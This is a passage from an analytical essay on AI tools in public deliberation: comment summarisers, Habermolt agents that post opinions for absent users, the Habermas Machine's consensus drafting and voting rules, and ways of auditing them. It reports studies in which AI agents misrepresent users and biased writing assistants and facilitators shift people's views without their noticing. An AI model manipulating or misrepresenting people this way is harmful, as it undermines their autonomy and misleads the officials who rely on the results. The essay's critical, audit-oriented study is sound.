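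A language model will probably put an unnamed experience into the nearest familiar category, because its training text has no better word for it. But a model that reads 1,000 comments might find that 30 people describe the same thing in different words, much as the women did by talking. It can only do this if it reads the stories themselves, because the details it needs to compare are lost if an earlier step has already reduced each story to "personal reasons".

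Many deliberative democrats accepted part of the criticism. John Dryzek agreed to admit testimony, stories and rhetoric if they coerced no one and connected the particular case to something more general. Seyla Benhabib was less willing, and answered Young that laws need reasons everyone can examine, which stories alone do not provide. She had a point, since the bottling company could easily find a likeable van driver whose job depends on lemonade sales, and the council could not learn from his story how many jobs were at risk.

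Dryzek's position is a sensible rule for meetings, where a neighbour can ask the cleaner what she thinks should follow from her story. A summariser who has only her text must decide that for her. Her comment could support later opening hours, better wages, a bus to the supermarket or a council that asks cleaners before it decides. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* recommends using models to turn personal stories into structured arguments, so that institutions can take them seriously. That might get her a hearing, but the model could easily write an argument she would not make. It would be safer to print her words next to any interpretation and ask her whether the interpretation is right.

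Current tools are mostly built for arguments. *AI and Deliberation* notes that theorists now recognise emotion, narrative and testimony as ways of reasoning, but that the classic ideal of verifiable reasons still dominates. Of the articles it reviewed, 66 dealt with the structure of discussions, often using programs that detect claims and work out which support or contradict one another. Such a program would find plenty to analyse in the dentist's comment but very little in the cleaner's.

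### Agents that speak for absent people

Residents wrote their own comments in the cases so far, but on Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text "memory". At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It also ranks the statements proposed to represent the group and may write one itself.

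Suppose the cleaner has told her agent about her shifts and her son's tea. The agent finds the council's forum and writes, "As a working parent, I support measures to improve children's diets." She might agree with this or be furious, but she is at work and doesn't know the agent has written it.

*Habermolt* gives some reason to worry about opinions that agents write from memory. These resembled one another more (0.745 on average, where 1 means identical) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect test because users may really agree. But longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that agents were often writing what the model tends to produce on a topic.

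Users can correct almost everything, including the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent wrote. They can also withdraw an opinion. The site then recalculates the group's result. A weekly email shows each user one recent action to check. Yet only eight of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Nothing on the site shows which, so a council would be guessing if it treated their silence as approval.

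The email can also miss the agent's misunderstandings, because a language model chooses which action to show by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory of the user. If the agent misunderstood the cleaner in the first interview, an opinion based on that misunderstanding will match the memory and look safe. If she finds the mistake and corrects the memory, only future opinions change. She has to find and correct the old ones herself, which is more work the more discussions her agent has joined. The site also does not record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind, so its designers cannot count how often agents get people wrong.

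### What each safeguard misses

The simplest protection is to link every claim in a summary to the comments behind it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that extracts evidence from the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness issues such as addictive design and subscription traps. Such links expose invented claims, which have no comments behind them, but they don't reveal omissions. Both summaries of our six comments would pass this check, because nothing in the first would lead a reader to the cleaner's comment.

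Zaghouani would therefore also let participants search from their own comment to any clauses it influenced. His design tests a comment's influence by regenerating the clause without it. This works for the cleaner, whose point nobody else makes. But if nine shopkeepers make the same objection, removing any one of their comments doesn't change the clause, and each might be told that his comment had no effect.

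The design also includes a measure of erasure, which rises when no clause resembles an important criticism. But a clause can resemble a criticism and still misstate it. Cunningham and colleagues show this with an invented debate about buying doughnuts for an office. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. Comparing the text speaker by speaker put the paraphrase ahead, but only by 0.56 to 0.50.

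Asking residents to approve their part of the summary would catch a swap like that, provided they read it. The dentist probably will, but the cleaner may not have time, so approval tends to protect people who do. It is also poor at catching errors in how positions are counted or merged. For example, the father can confirm that he mentioned school meals without noticing that the summary counts him as a yes.

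A separate summary of minority views would include the cleaner's view whether or not she answers her email, but someone must decide who is in the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared the people who thought their opinion was unusual with those whose answers a program found unusual, and the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. One person felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, though many others had written similar answers. Another, who wrote that AI helped with brewing kombucha, did not see this as a minority view. A council that used only one of these methods would miss most of the people the other would find. In a small town, a minority summary may also identify the person whose view it reports, which matters if she works for the bottling company.

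Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the comments on which the models disagree to a human reader. This uses limited reading time well, but it will not reveal a mistake that all the models share.

The auditor could also ask one person who favours the tax and one who opposes it to each write the summary that most helps their side without including a false sentence. If councillors would vote the same way after reading either, the choice of summary hardly matters. With our six comments, their votes might well differ, so they should read the comments themselves, which takes about a minute. With 4,000 comments, they could read a random 50, but would more likely than not miss an objection raised by only one person in a hundred.

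## Checking how common-ground statements are drafted and selected

Councillors can learn what residents think by reading their comments, but a common-ground statement would also give them a text that the residents have agreed to. Whoever drafts the statement decides what to mention and what to put first, and whoever selects among the drafts decides which ones the group sees. These choices can all affect how many people sign.

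### Wording and emphasis

Framing, which makes some aspects of an issue stand out more than others, can work through wording or emphasis. Equivalence framing expresses the same information in different words. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72% chose one programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

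Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed each student one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose report stressed free speech were more willing to tolerate such rallies than those whose report stressed public order.

An auditor can test whether wording affects support by swapping equivalent statements. "Three of the five residents support the tax" and "Two of the five residents do not support the tax" contain the same information, so if one version gets more signatures, the wording is responsible. This test doesn't work for emphasis, because a draft about children's teeth and a draft about shop closures give people different reasons, and a resident may sensibly sign one and refuse the other. Since no draft can mention everything, the auditor has to list the considerations residents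 raised and check which ones each draft omits.

Bakker and colleagues print a case where the drafting and selection are easy to check. Four participants discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three were against a ban, but two of them added that people should not smoke near children. The draft that the system selected supports a ban in public places, then says the home is private and people there should decide for themselves. It does not mention children. The participants rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7 on the seven-point agreement scale. Without the selection step, the same language model produced a draft that would ban smoking in homes where children are present, which the participants rated 4, 6, 2 and 4.

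Leaving out the children therefore did not reduce support for the selected draft. One participant had written that smoking should be banned around children, yet strongly agreed with the draft that left them out and was neutral about the one that put them first. Perhaps this person cared more about privacy. But children had no vote, so an omission that mattered mainly to them could not lower the score. The selected draft also opens with public places, which nobody had asked about, giving readers something easy to agree with before they reach the disputed part.

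### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine is the best-documented system for drafting such statements. Tessler and colleagues modelled it on the caucus mediator, a person who meets each side privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, which the others do not see.
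2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model, which is a second language model trained to predict preferences, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats the process to get several winners.
5. The participants rate and rank these winners, and the same voting rule picks one of them.
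6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high-quality, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs. If the reward model gives statement A a score of a and statement B a score of b for a person, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

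The reward model's only information about each participant is what they wrote, which averaged 65 words. It might have to predict how a shopkeeper would feel about 16 different compromises from a complaint about lost trade. Participants then vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election based on their predicted votes. They never see a draft that loses every simulated election, although someone could ask for something like it in a critique.

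### How the counting rule decides

The voting rule looks like a technical detail, but it can decide the result. The earlier system of Bakker and colleagues used predicted scores instead of rankings and combined them with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n participants, and α sets how much the formula favours the people who like a draft least. If α is 0, W is the mean score. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Bakker and colleagues call this extreme "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. (At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so they multiply the n scores and take the nth root.)

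The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which needs only rankings. It compares the candidate statements two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. If none does, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than any chain from B to A.

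Tessler and colleagues chose a method of this kind because it keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. Suppose three residents favour a tax, but each ranks a slightly different version of the pro-tax draft first. If the program counted only first choices, each version would get one vote, and a single anti-tax draft could win with two.

The rules can also disagree when there are no copies. Suppose five residents, Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Ed, consider three drafts. One reads "We support a tax on sugary drinks" and another "We oppose a tax on sugary drinks". The last is a vague balance: "The council should weigh children's health against the cost to families and shops." Dev runs a shop. The residents' scores on the seven-point scale are:

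| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ed | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| No tax | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The balance wins if the drafts are compared by their mean scores or by their lowest scores. In pairwise votes, however, the tax draft beats both the no-tax draft and the balance by three votes to two, because Ana, Ben and Cara prefer it to each of them. The Schulze method would therefore select "We support a tax on sugary drinks" for publication, although Dev and Ed disagree with it.

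The balance draft seems kinder to Dev and Ed, but it gives the council very little guidance. Officials could introduce the tax or abandon it and claim the group's support either way. By choosing a rule that avoids upsetting anyone, the designer may leave the decision to whoever interprets the statement. The tax draft at least commits the group to something, but two of the five members reject its "We".

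Choosing the rule is an exercise of power in Foucault's sense, because the person who configures the software can change what the group appears to have agreed without altering an opinion or hiding a score. An official who has seen the drafts and the predictions could pick the rule that gives the result he wants. The residents should choose the rule, or at least know what it is, before anyone writes a draft.

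There are good arguments for rankings. Averaging assumes that Ana's 5 means the same as Dev's 5, which Tessler and colleagues call questionable in their 2026 paper, and they add that it may reward people who overstate their likes and dislikes. If Ana alone lowers her score for the balance from 5 to 1, its mean drops to 4.2 and the tax draft wins. If the council goes by the lowest score, Dev can do the same thing, and the no-tax draft wins because its lowest score is 2. Neither change affects the result of the pairwise votes. Tactical ranking can still work in other cases, as it can under any ranking rule for three or more options that doesn't let one person decide the result. In the machine's simulated election, residents would have to exaggerate in their written opinions, because the program uses those opinions to predict their votes.

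But rankings don't show how much people care. If the tax would ruin Dev, while Ana, Ben and Cara only slightly prefer it, their rankings would be the same as if the stakes were reversed. A council that wants to protect people from serious losses has reason to look at scores as well.

No voting rule can correct wrong predictions. Suppose Cara writes in a dialect that the reward model handles badly, and the model wrongly predicts that she would rank the balance first and the tax draft second. The balance then beats both the tax draft and the no-tax draft by three to two. A mistake about one person has changed the winner, even though the program gave every predicted vote equal weight. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may predict less well for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest that the program could account for its uncertainty or ask a participant to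 clarify.

The choice of rule may matter less often in practice than the invented case suggests. Bakker and colleagues selected drafts by the mean, the product and the lowest score, and found no reliable differences in how participants rated them. Drafts chosen by the mean even did slightly better with the least satisfied person than drafts chosen to satisfy that person. Bakker and colleagues think selecting by the mean already helped dissenters. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too similar for the rule to make much difference. The auditor can check a particular case by applying each rule to the discarded drafts, and can turn to other questions if the same draft always wins.

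One of those questions is which candidates the drafting model produced, since nobody can vote for a compromise it did not write. Tessler and colleagues say the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for varying the candidates beyond preventing exact duplicates. They would like the set to reflect the range of opinion proportionally and to try different framings. Another approach is to publish several statements. *Habermolt* cites work by Fish and others on choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. For the five residents, such a set might contain the tax draft to represent three people and the no-tax draft to represent the other two.

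### What the 2023 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom they recruited online.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a share of choices, though Zaghouani reports it as a share of participants. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

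This is a modest win over amateur mediators. Professionals might have done better, and neither side got to revise its statement after criticism. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But the panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage may therefore be partly due to better writing.

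Revising the statements in response to participants' critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

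Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages for and against a proposal grew by about eight points on average. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When other participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the effect may come from private mediation itself, whether by a human or a machine.

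Participants' own accounts are more mixed. After 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and after 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. The two answers are compatible if the machine put a view they already held into better words or added qualifications they were happy to accept.

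The virtual citizens' assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Its members heard no experts, and it lacked the fact-finding stage that most such assemblies include. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. These analyses were exploratory, and the evidence for three of the five shifts was weaker.

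All these results come from small groups of paid participants and an old model. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they gave instructions but no special training. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a council choosing a system today would need new comparisons.

### More weight in the text, fewer people on the side

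The paper in *Science* supports two different accounts of how the minority fared in the experiments. Zaghouani reports that the machine's statements incorporated dissenting voices and did not simply appeal to majorities. A critic could reply that the participants mostly moved towards the majority.

Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into lists of numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and found where each opinion and group statement fell on it. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need to reproduce the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore gave dissenters more influence over the text than their numbers alone would have.

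This influence was still limited. If supporters of a tax are at +1 and opponents at −1, a weight of 0.29 for the opponents puts the statement at 0.42 (0.71 − 0.29). A weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28, which is closer to the opponents but still on the supporters' side. The measure also captures only a text's stance, and only roughly, since its correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.64. "We support a modest tax" is probably closer to Dev's position than "We support a tax", but neither sentence mentions his shop. An auditor would have to read the statements to check whether they include the minority's reasons.

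Participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the machine gave minorities extra weight in the revised text. About 77% of rounds in the three main sets of groups began with some disagreement. The side that started as the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Participants' ratings also moved towards the majority position on average.

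Tessler and colleagues tested whether participants moved because they had read so many statements that favoured the majority. They found no relationship between the share of such statements a group saw and how far its members moved, and concluded that the content of the statements changed people's minds. The test does not establish this, because participants might also have given way after inferring from a single draft that they were outnumbered.

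### Whether agreement is the right goal

Tessler and colleagues named their machine after Habermas because, they say, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández calls this a misunderstanding. Habermas thinks people who argue must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. It does not follow that we should judge a discussion by whether it ends in agreement, and in a late article Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Volpe, as summarised by Zaghouani, makes the same point and suggests that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating.

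They seem right about Habermas. Witnesses speak to be believed, but nobody would judge a trial by how many witnesses the jury believed. Similarly, if a council rewards its mediator for agreement, a discussion that correctly concludes that the participants want incompatible things will look like a failure.

Palomo Hernández goes further and says the design excludes any ending without agreement. This is only partly true. The voting rule nearly always returns a winner, but the winner need not have everyone's support, as the tax draft shows, and the statement can also report a disagreement. However, the group has no way to reject all the drafts.

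His objection to the machine's fairness rule is partly out of date. He describes the rule as maximising the group's average satisfaction, which was true of the 2022 system, whereas the Habermas Machine counts rankings. But his underlying complaint applies to both systems. He thinks deliberation should let people work out together what they ought to want, while the machine takes their preferences as given and only tries to satisfy them. Participants do read a draft, criticise it and sometimes change their minds, so their preferences aren't entirely fixed, but they do this thinking alone.

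Palomo Hernández counts four occasions on which a participant acts, two for writing and two for evaluating statements. Dev can never ask Ana how many fillings the tax would prevent, or answer her when she says that shops will adapt. The process also has no place for a shopkeepers' association, a union or a party, which might carry the discussion to people outside the group. Palomo Hernández compares the process to a factory where automation leaves workers with small, repetitive tasks. That seems harsh, since critiquing a draft takes some thought. The lack of exchange between participants is a more serious problem, because Habermas's rules let everyone question what others assert.

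In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. He doubts that this counts as deliberation, because he thinks people come to understand what others value, and learn to respect them, through the friction that the machine removes. He points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants' attitudes to one another changed. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a group has resolved its disagreement or only agreed on wording. He also worries that people who regard the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

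The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would object even to a warm and lively meeting if its aim was consensus. In a 1999 article, she argued that reasoning can't eliminate political conflict, and that every consensus reflects a temporary balance of power and excludes someone. She wanted democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their own side but accept the other side's right to do the same. On this view, the balance draft is worse than the tax draft. Dev could openly oppose a tax that others had demanded, but he would find it hard to campaign against a sentence that he has signed and that commits nobody to anything.

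Mouffe's account is a useful warning about vague statements, but the residents may need some text before they can act, and not every agreed text hides a conflict. For example, Dev and Ana might both sincerely want the school to have a working drinking fountain.

Tessler and colleagues answer several of these objections in their 2026 paper, a version of which they presented in April 2025. They cite Sætra and Mouffe, but not Palomo Hernández or Volpe. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and the group could use it as the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People might also accept a statement they dislike because they think the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's output as a proposal that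 participants can criticise and reject, meant to support discussion without forcing opinions into one perspective.

A common-ground statement can include disagreement, which answers the charge that it must hide conflict. For the five residents, a better draft might read: "We agree that children here drink too much sugar. We disagree about whether a tax would help and who should bear the cost." Mouffe might still ask who decided what the disagreement was about. Dev may think the real issue is whether the council cares about small shops at all, in which case the draft has framed his position in terms he didn't choose.

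Tessler and colleagues accept in their reply that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when people never meet. They call it an open question whether a group needs these to write a good proposal or to carry it out later. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure. These responses answer part of the complaint in Communications of the ACM, but people can learn what their opponents think without coming to respect them.

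Tessler and colleagues also say that the machine's task does not include collecting opinions or managing a live conversation, so other people or systems would have to do both. A human facilitator could also edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the group. This division of work suits a council that still holds meetings. But a council may well buy the system because meetings cost too much, and its residents would then get only what the machine provides.

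Their plan for larger groups should be checked too. To avoid bland statements, they propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, which would make errors easier to find. But repeated grouping can misrepresent how much support a view has. If a bare majority carried each level, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. This is very unlikely if residents are assigned at random, so the auditor should find out who assigned them and how.

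### Whether selecting for endorsement is strategic

The Habermas Machine's designers built it to maximise endorsement. We can therefore ask whether a person who selected statements the way it does would be acting strategically, that is, aiming for a result whether or not reasons convince anyone.

In Bakker and colleagues' study, groups that began divided agreed unanimously with the trained model's drafts in 31.9% of rounds without selection and 40.8% with it. The system had become better at picking texts that people would accept, without anyone contributing a new argument. Tessler and colleagues likewise report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement of statements in the later system. Selecting statements this way is much like testing 16 versions of a speech on a panel and delivering the most popular one.

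The designers can reasonably reply that their design gives some credit for reasons, at least as readers perceive them. Bakker and colleagues told participants that a high-quality statement should justify its position, and they trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. Tessler and colleagues also used quality ratings to train their reward model. Endorsement can also reflect reasons directly. If Dev refuses every draft that ignores his shop, a system that predicts his refusal is somewhat more likely to select a draft that addresses his objection. Human mediators also look for acceptable wording, and we don't usually consider that deceptive.

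But a good mediator would be dissatisfied to learn that Dev had signed because the draft sounded friendly, and might go back to him about the shop. The selection step counts an endorsement the same whether people accept the draft's reasons or merely like its tone, so selecting for endorsement is strategic by design. It is not manipulation when the designers are open about it. Tessler and colleagues told their participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they published its objective. A council that called the machine "neutral" and never mentioned that it selects for endorsement would be much closer to manipulating its residents.

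A strategic step also does not necessarily make the whole discussion strategic. The residents can still be convinced by reasons if they can compare the winning draft with the losing ones, question one another about it, and reject every draft. The council should let them choose "none of these" and publish how many do.

Requiring a high level of support would not be enough. If the council accepted only drafts that at least four of the five residents somewhat agreed with, the tax draft and the no-tax draft would both fail and the vague draft about balance would pass. Ana's group may find it more useful to have a report that three residents want the tax and two do not, with each person's reasons and no statements on behalf of the whole group.

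## Testing whether agreement came from reasons or from the mediator

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Ed all sign a draft that supports the drinks tax. Each tells the council that the process was fair, and nobody wrote anything rude. The council still can't tell from this whether reasons convinced them. If the mediator had nudged all five towards the draft without their noticing, they couldn't have reported it, and their feedback would look the same. This also applies to the endorsements that Tessler and colleagues report for the Habermas Machine.

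### What satisfaction and politeness leave out

In the larger of two experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 675 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that asked for reasons and stepped in when the group seemed to agree too early. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred having a facilitator. Nearly 200 of their comments praised the AI for including everyone, although members' shares of the talking were about as uneven as they were without it.

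The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Compared with having no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that asked for reasons and 3.8 points less with the AI that summarised. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the AI often repeated one member's proposed split, which made an unusual suggestion look like a natural starting point.

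This may be right, but the shift alone does not prove it, because an AI that asks people to justify themselves might also lead them to change their minds for good reasons. The researchers had not planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, so other groups would need to repeat the result. The result does show that a facilitator can change a decision while the level of agreement stays the same and the participants are pleased with the process.

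Satisfaction can also rise when nobody's influence has changed. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI posted arguments against the view most members were coming to share. This improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. But across all conditions, 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preferences. This figure doesn't prove that the groups ignored good arguments, because three seniors can outvote one junior and may sometimes have been right. Still, a council that looked only at the satisfaction scores might think the AI had given juniors more say.

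Politeness scores have a different gap. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list argument quality and speakers' sincerity among the blind spots of the Discourse Quality Index. Someone could courteously say "We should tax lemonade because it is fizzy", which has the form of a justification but gives a weak reason.

A transcript full of relevant reasons doesn't show that the decision depended on them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups worked on a puzzle about which city should host a sporting event. Each member held different facts about the cities, so the group had to pool these facts to see which city was best. Groups with an AI facilitator shared more of the facts, but neither human nor AI facilitation significantly affected the final choice.

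### Influence that people do not notice

The clearest evidence of unnoticed influence comes from writing aids. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society while a model set to favour one side suggested how to continue their sentences. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the study had more than 1,500 participants, and that those with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Their answers to a later survey shifted too. People who spent five minutes on their five sentences were also affected, so haste does not explain the result.

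Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, extended the work to 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the model's position on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Most participants were unaware that the model's suggestions were biased.

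Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people both before and after the task, and "nothing helped". This suggests that a council probably couldn't deal with bias by printing a notice above the comment box.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the slanted suggestions moved people more than ready-written arguments did. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, reading them should have been about as effective. The researchers think people came to hold the views because they had, in effect, written them. Writing might also make people think harder about an argument, so reasons could still explain part of the shift. But the comparison, together with the participants' unawareness, makes it unlikely that reasons explain all of it.

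Naaman called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. It is manipulation in Habermas's sense only if someone knows about the slant and hides it, as the researchers did for the experiment.

These results do not apply directly to a mediator that drafts statements. Users of the Habermas Machine write their opinions without suggestions, then read a text that they know a machine wrote. The risk would be greater if the council added a "help me write" button to its form, because the slant could then enter the opinions before they reached the mediator. An auditor who compared the draft with the opinions would not detect this slant, because the opinions would already contain it.

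Writing help can also mislead the other residents. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without help from one of three leading models. The researchers collected nearly three million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs and concluded that the help distorts how readers perceive writers and their opinions. If Dev replies to a polished version of Ana's comment, he may be answering a position she doesn't quite hold.

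### Whether preferences follow from considerations

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) describes a political science measure called the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which doesn't depend on how satisfied or polite participants are. It measures meta-consensus, which is agreement on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. People can have it while disagreeing on the decision. Ana and Dev have it if both accept that the tax would help children's teeth and hurt small shops, and each can see why the other, who weighs these effects differently, reaches another conclusion.

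Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, such as "Children here drink too much sugar". Each participant also ranks a handful of policies, and these rankings are their preferences. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one Spearman correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. A Spearman correlation measures how similarly two people order the same items, where 1 means the same order, −1 the opposite order, and 0 no relation.

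If two people's considerations are fairly similar, their preferences should be about as similar. The gap between the two correlations shows how far they depart from this. In the form that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives, the index is:

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × the sum over all pairs of |correlation of considerations − correlation of preferences|

The vertical bars mean that the size of each gap counts and its direction does not, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev take the survey:

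| Pair | Before: considerations | Before: preferences | Gap | After: considerations | After: preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Dev | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Dev | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The gaps before the discussion add up to 0.9. With three pairs, the DRI is 1 − (2/3 × 0.9), or 0.4. Afterwards they add up to 0.45, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3 × 0.45), or 0.7.

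Most of the rise comes from Ana and Dev. At first, they agreed about much of the problem but ranked the policies in almost unrelated orders. Perhaps Dev had put every version of the tax last, then learned that one version came with help for small shops and moved it up. But the gap could also have shrunk to 0.2 without Dev moving towards Ana. If he had realised that he cared less about sugar than he had thought, the correlation between their considerations might have fallen to 0.1 while the correlation between their preferences stayed at −0.1. The two would then have disagreed more clearly than before.

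A perfect score is 1. Flechtner gives the lowest possible score as −1, but under the formula, two people with identical considerations and opposite rankings have a gap of 2 and score −3. Real groups mostly score between 0 and 1.

A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, shows why the measure could be useful here. Twelve people spent four days on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. At first they agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about what to do, and their DRI was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided the public into camps. By the end the DRI had risen to 0.49 because, on this account, the jurors had escaped a framing that others had imposed on them.

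The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, by about 0.11 on average in their statistical model. They also had two control groups that took the survey twice without deliberating. The index rose by 0.02 in one and fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in the other, which had 20 people. Chance alone may move a small group's score by as much as a typical deliberation does, so the council would need a control group before attributing a rise of 0.1 to deliberation.

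A score can also improve because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics walked out once they realised their views would not prevail, and the DRI of those who stayed went up. An auditor should check how many people took the first survey but not the second.

### Whether a mediator could raise the score by itself

Niemeyer and colleagues consider whether something other than reasoning could explain the gains. They argue that pressure to conform should lower the index, because people would change their preferences to fit in without changing their considerations. If people conformed on both preferences and considerations, the index would rise, but participants who still disagreed on both also became more consistent. Participants also answer the survey in private, so they gain nothing socially by pretending.

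They are more careful about framing, conceding that participants might unconsciously adopt a framework that experts provide and that this could raise the index. They think this unlikely because the framework would have to be comprehensive and persuade a group with diverse views, and they found no sign of it in their data. Flechtner's summary calls the index "robust" to expert framing, which is stronger than the original claim.

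The claim is reasonable for the forums they studied. A single frame was unlikely to dominate there because participants heard advocates from different sides and talked to one another. Anyone who found an expert's framework odd could say so, and others could take up the doubt. A process like the Habermas Machine's lacks these conditions, because residents never talk to one another and one system writes all the group statements they read.

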